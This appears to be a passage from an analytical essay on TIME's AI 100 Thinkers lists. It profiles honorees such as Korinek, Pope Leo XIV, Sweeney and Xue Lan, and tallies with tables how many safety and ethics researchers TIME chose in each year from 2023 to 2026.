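The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects jobs to change radically and takes self-improving AI seriously. This is a good criticism of the 2024 model, in which firms can use machines for a task as soon as the technology allows. The 2026 model makes the speed of adoption a separate assumption that readers can change.

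### Who would need help

Korinek wants governments to build stronger safety nets before they need them, so that "people's basic needs are met, and that we preserve people's dignity", as he told TIME. He also argues that the United States can't keep its lead in technology without broad public support, and that people who lose from AI won't support it unless they share in the gains. The 2024 paper also examines slowing automation down, which could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing part of its output.

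It is less clear how much redistribution this would take. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to about 45%, but GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Since $0.45 \times 1.32 \approx 0.60$, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI. Tabarrok (2026) picks out this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* because it supports his argument that workers' income need not fall when their share does.

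The arithmetic is right, but the total doesn't show how income is distributed. Nearly a fifth of cognitive workers in that scenario have no job, so others must be earning more. Almost all the extra output goes to people who own capital, whose income ends up about 80% higher than it would without AI. Tabarrok's point weakens the case for compensating workers in general by 2030, but does little to weaken the case for helping those who lose their jobs. A government would have plenty of new capital income to tax to pay for that help, though a country that imports its AI might lose the wages and have few of the profits to tax.

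### Leo XIV and the first industrial revolution

Leo XIV chose his name partly because of AI. Two days after becoming pope in May 2025, he told the cardinals that Leo XIII had "addressed the social question" during the first great industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice, and labor". Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, wrote *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on the condition of workers. According to Catholic News Agency, it rejected both socialism and an unrestrained market, and called for competing interests to cooperate, with the dignity of the person at the centre.

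In a speech to a Vatican conference on AI and corporate governance in June 2025, Pope Leo XIV spoke of AI's promise for health care and scientific discovery. But he worried about its effect on "humanity's openness to truth and beauty" and on people's ability to grasp reality, and he warned that people could use it for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. These worries go beyond Korinek's, because people could become less able to tell what is true even if a government replaced every lost wage.

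Under Pope Francis, the Vatican pushed for a binding international treaty on AI. Under Leo, it has also been talking more with technology companies. Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture and education department, said in August 2025 that this dialogue was intensifying and that "an element of trust" had emerged (America Magazine, 2025). Tighe also warned about AI's hidden environmental costs and its effect on jobs, and he expected the subject to be a priority for Leo.

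The comparison with Leo XIII may not hold in the most alarming case in Korinek's model. Factory owners in the 1890s had a reason to compromise with their workers, because a factory without workers produced nothing. Owners of machines that could do every task wouldn't need workers, so an appeal for cooperation would have to rely on conscience or law. The Church can't make laws for companies, but it has 1.4 billion members, which is why TIME thought Leo XIV could become a formidable counterweight to Silicon Valley.

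### Breazeal and AI lessons for children

Cynthia Breazeal wants children to understand AI before they have to live and work with it. She works on this through MIT RAISE, whose Day of AI gives teachers free lessons on how AI systems work and where they fail. According to TIME, RAISE has produced hundreds of hours of free material for schools since 2021 and reached around a million students in 170 countries.

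Her reasoning comes from her work in social robotics, the study of machines that interact with people socially, which she helped start nearly 30 years ago. In that work she saw how a designer's choices affect the way people relate to a machine. She hopes that children who understand this will grow up to build safer technology. In her experience, children often grasp intuitively that AI has uses and limits. Working with them in person gives her some hope, MIT RAISE reported.

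The lessons have reached a million students in 170 countries, an average of fewer than 6,000 per country, and that figure doesn't measure what the students learned. A good lesson might help a child notice that a chatbot encourages attachment, but only the company that makes the chatbot, or a regulator, can change how it behaves. Megan Garcia, an activist whom TIME listed as a Shaper, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with one of its chatbots and died by suicide.

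### Sweeney and records without names

Latanya Sweeney showed that removing names from data often fails to make people anonymous. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she used 1990 census data to estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode could together single out 87% of Americans. Organisations that shared medical records often removed the names but left in those three details. Voter lists had the same details alongside names, so anyone could match the two to identify patients. When the computer scientist Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data, he got 63%.

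Her remedy was k-anonymity. Whoever holds the data makes the identifying details less precise until each record shares them with at least $k-1$ others. With $k=5$, a record might show only a year of birth and part of a postcode, so that at least five people fit it. This makes a person's record harder to find but doesn't always hide what it contains. If all five people have the same illness, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns the diagnosis.

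The problem has grown because AI developers want more personal data than a hospital used to share. Sweeney has co-written a framework for "AI Data Communities", in which small and medium-sized companies would pool data to build AI tools without giving up people's privacy, the Harvard Gazette reported. In June 2025 her lab at Harvard released MyPrivacyPolls, which lets whistleblowers pass on information anonymously. Workers at AI companies could use it to warn about a product before its release, though outsiders would find anonymous warnings harder to check.

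### The people behind the data

Paola Ricaurte Quijano is concerned with whose culture and interests AI reflects. She helped create the AI Decolonial Manyfesto, a bilingual text that rejects "Western-centric" biases in AI, and co-founded Tierra Común, a group that campaigns for the decolonisation of data. Decolonial scholars argue that colonial-era relations persist, with poorer countries supplying raw material and richer ones keeping the profits. Ricaurte Quijano also helped set up the Feminist AI Research Network, which supports more inclusive AI. But training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a community that wants AI to reflect its own culture will often have to start from a large company's model.

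Milagros Miceli, a Shaper, studies data labellers, many of whom earn only dollars or even pennies an hour, often in distressing conditions. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, she grew uncomfortable when her research won praise but nothing changed for the people in it. So in the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in July 2024, workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. The first group had 16 researchers, from countries including Kenya, Syria, Brazil and Germany. A group that small can't establish how common bad conditions are, but its members can describe their workplaces in detail that an employer would be unlikely to give a visiting academic.

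Karen Hao, a journalist who was covering OpenAI years before ChatGPT, makes the colonial comparison in the title of her bestseller, *Empire of AI*. She accepts that Sam Altman may have started with altruistic intentions, and attributes his compromises to a pursuit of power. A book about one man can make his character seem more important than it is. If Bengio is right about the commercial pressure to automate, a different chief executive might have made many of the same compromises.

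### Film and art

David Jancso is on the list because he was honest about using AI. He edited *The Brutalist*, a film about a Hungarian-Jewish Holocaust survivor who emigrates to the United States, and used software from the Ukrainian firm Respeecher to improve the Hungarian dialogue of its stars, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. The film received ten Oscar nominations, including one for Jancso's editing (Nover, 2025, *An Oscar for AI-enhanced films?*). His disclosure caused an uproar in Hollywood.

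Brody and Jones had performed the roles themselves, so this was far from replacing an actor. A critic could still object that awards voters were judging performances that software had altered. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has addressed a related problem in its video-game contracts, which require transparency, consent and payment when a company makes an AI replica of a performer. Transparency is hard to get without such rules, because an editor who saw what happened to Jancso might choose not to disclose using AI.

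Ryoji Ikeda works with mathematicians and physicists to turn data from NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project into sound and light. He showed his *data-verse* trilogy at the High Museum in Atlanta in 2025. TIME's entry on him describes the art but includes no opinion about AI.

### Which of them address catastrophic risk

Most of this group are on the list for work on harms that AI already causes or may soon cause. TIME's entries for Breazeal, Sweeney, Ricaurte Quijano, Jancso and Hao don't mention extinction or loss of control. Leo's warning about conflict comes closer to those risks, but it concerns people who misuse AI.

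Korinek said in a video published with Cole's article that the result could be close to utopian if AI is well aligned with people, but that it could also be "disastrous" on a scale that is difficult to imagine. His wage scenarios leave out the disastrous outcome. They describe economies in which people still own the machines and governments can still tax them, so a safety net would not protect people if they lost control of AI altogether.

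Xue Lan, a policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, works on the risk most directly. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in Science with Bengio and others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. When government AI safety institutes from several countries met that November, China had no such body and took no part in the formal meetings. Xue saw this as a problem, and he and his colleagues announced the China AI Safety and Development Association shortly before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, but those discussions won't by themselves stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

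## How the section's makeup compares with 2023 and 2024

Safety researchers held six places in the Thinkers section in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. The number of researchers who study AI's present harms or criticise exaggerated claims about it fell from nine to four, then to three. By 2025, almost half the people in the section belonged to neither group and didn't build AI models.

### How the count works

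The 2023 section had 25 people in 24 entries, because the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shared one. The 2023 roster printed by Daily Tribune left out one Leader, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). TIME's 2024 roster has 23 Thinkers, and the complete 2025 section has 25.

The sorting follows these rules:

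- A person's field is what they mainly worked on when the edition came out, even if something else made them famous. Geoffrey Hinton helped invent modern neural networks, but he counts under safety in 2023 because he had left Google that spring to speak about AI's dangers.
- Safety includes forecasting and campaigning as well as research and testing. Ethics includes criticism of inflated claims about AI.
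- Model building covers anyone who designs, trains or shapes AI models, including models for a single use such as medicine. A company's chief scientist goes here unless the company exists mainly for safety.
- Policy scholars, economists, journalists, educators, artists and everyone else go under "other".
- The employer is the one in the title TIME printed. Academic institutes count as universities, and a title with no employer counts as "other".

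| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6: Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | 8: Beth Barnes, Yoshua Bengio, Katja Grace, Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Chris Olah, Ilya Sutskever | 3: Bengio, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo |
| AI ethics | 9: Emily M. Bender, Abeba Birhane, Rumman Chowdhury, Kate Crawford, Timnit Gebru, Sayash Kapoor, Margaret Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan, Inioluwa Deborah Raji | 4: Iason Gabriel, Amba Kak, Chinasa T. Okolo, Ben Zhao | 3: Khlaaf, Ricaurte Quijano, Sweeney |
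| Model building | 8: Kalika Bali, Yejin Choi, Pushmeet Kohli, Yann LeCun, Shane Legg, Fei-Fei Li, Shakir Mohamed, Ilya Sutskever | 3: Amanda Askell, Albert Gu, Patrick Lewis | 7: Barzilay, Choi, Dean, Jang, Kaplan, Pachocki, Rosman |
| Other | 2: Paul Scharre, Yi Zeng | 8: Marques Brownlee, Andrej Karpathy, Ray Kurzweil, Ethan Mollick, Dwarkesh Patel, Becky Pringle, Helen Toner, Andrew Yao | 12: Breazeal, Congreve, Fish, Hao, Ikeda, Jancso, Korinek, Leo XIV, Neven, Pliny, Woodward, Xue |

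| Employer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| University | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Other | 9 | 15 | 10 |

### How much depends on the borderline cases

Quite a few people could go in a different row. Sutskever could count as a safety researcher or a model builder in either year. In 2023 he was OpenAI's chief scientist and, with Leike, led its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. By 2024 he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company trying to build such an AI and make it safe. Askell and Jang should go in the same row, because Askell's work shaping the character of Anthropic's model Claude is close to what Jang did at OpenAI.

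A narrow count of safety researchers leaves out Hinton, who was warning about AI more than researching it, and Sutskever in 2024. A broad count adds Legg, Sutskever and Zeng in 2023; Askell, Gabriel, Toner and Yao in 2024; and Jang, Kaplan, Khlaaf, Pliny and Xue in 2025. Fish is in none of the three counts because he studies harm to models rather than harm caused by them.

| Safety researchers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
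|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Main count | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Broad count | 9 | 12 | 8 |

2024 is highest and 2025 lowest on all three counts. But 2025 is only one person below 2023 on the broad count, so the drop between those two years is weak evidence of a real change. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is at least four people on every count.

The evidence for a decline in ethics researchers after 2023 is stronger. Even without Narayanan and Kapoor, who are best known for testing claims about what AI can do, the 2023 section had seven. The most generous counts are four for 2024 and five for 2025, and the 2025 count reaches five only if it includes Karen Hao and the pope.

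Lab staff made up about a quarter of the section each year, but the kind of employee changed. Four of the five in 2024 (Askell, Gabriel, Leike and Olah) worked on how models should behave or on understanding and controlling them. The seven in 2025 included three chief scientists, the head of a consumer app and the founder of a quantum computing group.

The fall in university staff from ten to three is partly due to counting people by the titles TIME gave them. TIME described Zhao as the inventor of Nightshade (a tool that artists use to make their images harmful to train on), Mollick as an author and Toner as a former OpenAI board member. All three worked at universities, and including them raises the 2024 figure to six.

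### Who came back

Across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 Thinkers sections, 67 different people filled 73 places. Only Bengio was a Thinker in all three years. Sutskever and Leike were Thinkers in 2023 and 2024, Kokotajlo in 2024 and 2025, and Choi in 2023 and 2025. No other 2025 Thinker had been on the list before, in any section.

Nine of the 2024 honorees had also been on the 2023 list. Six were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Jensen Huang, Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, who all run or have run large technology or AI companies. The other three were Bengio, Leike and Sutskever, so every returning Thinker that year was a safety researcher on the main count. None of the nine ethics researchers from 2023 appeared anywhere on the 2024 list or among the 2025 Thinkers.

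The 2025 change is clearer among the newcomers than in the totals. Five safety researchers were new in 2024, but only one, Marius Hobbhahn, was new in 2025. The 2024 newcomers were: Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR; Grace, who surveys experts about AI's future; Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute; Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; and Kokotajlo.

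### Moves between sections

Counts for a single section can be misleading because TIME moves people between sections even when their jobs stay the same. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic in all three years, but TIME listed him as a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader in 2025. TIME also moved Steve Huffman, who runs Reddit, from Shaper to Leader.

Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li were Thinkers in 2023 and Shapers in 2025. Daily Tribune lists them in 2023 as professors at Berkeley and Stanford respectively. In 2025 TIME called Russell co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and Li co-director of Stanford's AI institute and chief executive of the start-up World Labs. Perhaps the editors had come to see them as people who run organisations, but TIME has not explained the moves. If Russell had remained a Thinker, the 2025 section would have had four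 safety researchers.

Some of the best-known people in AI safety were never listed as Thinkers in these editions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, were Shapers in 2023. Their work is much closer to that of Christiano, a Thinker that year, than to that of the politicians in their section.

The safety count therefore needs to be repeated with Thinkers and Shapers combined. For 2023, including Shapers adds Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. For 2024, it adds Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung and Matt Clifford of its British counterpart.

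| Thinkers and Shapers together | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 60 |
| Safety researchers, testers and campaigners | 9 | 11 |
| Share | 17% | 18% |

The share of Thinkers connected to safety rose from 24% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, but the share across the Thinkers and Shapers together barely changed. This is partly because the Shapers grew from 27 people to 37, and most of the additional people had nothing to do with safety. The combined share is 19% in 2023 and 20% in 2024 if it includes two borderline policy figures, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2023 and the California state senator Scott Wiener in 2024. Much of the apparent growth in safety therefore comes from which section TIME put people in.

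It is unclear whether the 2025 drop would hold up under the same test. With Russell, the combined number is at least four. To match the 2024 share, about six more of the 28 Shaper entries in 2025 would have to be safety people. That is possible, but it would be a large increase from the three in each earlier year. Until someone classifies all 28, the drop is established only for the Thinkers section.

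The decline in ethics entries also looks different when the Thinkers and Shapers are counted together. The 2024 Shapers included Francesca Mani, a teenage campaigner against deepfakes; Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi, who organise content moderators; and the president of a screenwriters' union. TIME was clearly still interested in the harm AI does now, but it more often chose people who had experienced that harm or represented those who had, and less often chose academics who study it.

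### Why the section changed

TIME's preference for new names is the best-documented explanation, and the turnover figures are consistent with it. One can infer that it probably reduced the chances of ethics researchers in particular, since the first edition had already included nine of the most prominent. The preference can't be the whole explanation, because it should have reduced safety researchers' chances too, but TIME made exceptions for three of them in 2024 and found five new ones.

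Each year's news explains more. Five of the 23 Thinkers in 2024 had left OpenAI or its board since the first edition: Karpathy, Kokotajlo, Leike, Sutskever and Toner. Toner and Sutskever were on the board that briefly fired Altman in November 2023, and Leike and Kokotajlo left the company and publicly criticized its approach to safety. Had there been less turmoil at OpenAI, the 2024 section would probably have included fewer safety researchers. The 2025 section also reflects that year's news, which included a new pope, an Oscar controversy and a bestseller about OpenAI. TIME's staff did review the year's main AI stories, but linking a story to a particular person's selection is again an inference.

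This explanation doesn't fit the 2023 section well, because ethics researchers outnumbered safety researchers nine to six even though the extinction statement came out that year. The editors said they wanted to include outsiders grappling with ethical questions, which better explains that edition.

A third possible influence is who reports the list. At the foot of the 2024 roster, TIME disclosed that Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay had joined the magazine through the Tarbell fellowship for early-career journalists. The fellowship's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that is also a major funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna, was listed as a Leader in the same edition. TIME said it maintained editorial independence from both organisations. A sceptic could suspect that the fellowship made safety researchers more visible to the magazine.

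The bylines give this little support. Billy Perrigo, whom the disclosure doesn't cover, profiled five of the first ten Thinkers in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024), including Sutskever and Olah. Booth and Pillay profiled the other five, of whom only Leike is a safety researcher on the main count. Both were still reporting the list in 2025, when the number of safety researchers fell to three, so the fellowship can't account for the drop. It could still have had some effect, because a byline doesn't show who suggested a name.

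### Whether the 2025 pattern lasted

The August 2026 edition is only a partial check. It has 24 Thinkers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026). The Russian journalist Вильтовский's *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists Sutskever, the YouTuber Hank Green and the writer Andy Masley among them. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) names a fourth, Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability.

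Three of those four would go under "other", as the 2025 pattern would predict. But four names out of 24 are too few to establish the section's makeup, and reporters tend to pick out the famous and the surprising. The four do fit the idea that TIME follows the news. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026) reported that Jacobs cited the race to build data centres among the year's developments. Parker's profile is about the energy and water that data centres use, and Masley is known for arguing that people exaggerate AI's environmental cost.

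The 2026 edition also brought back several of the original Thinkers. Besides Sutskever, 凤凰网 names Li and LeCun, though under a heading that combines Shapers and Thinkers, and TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026) shows that Tegmark returned too. LeCun and Tegmark had been absent since 2023.
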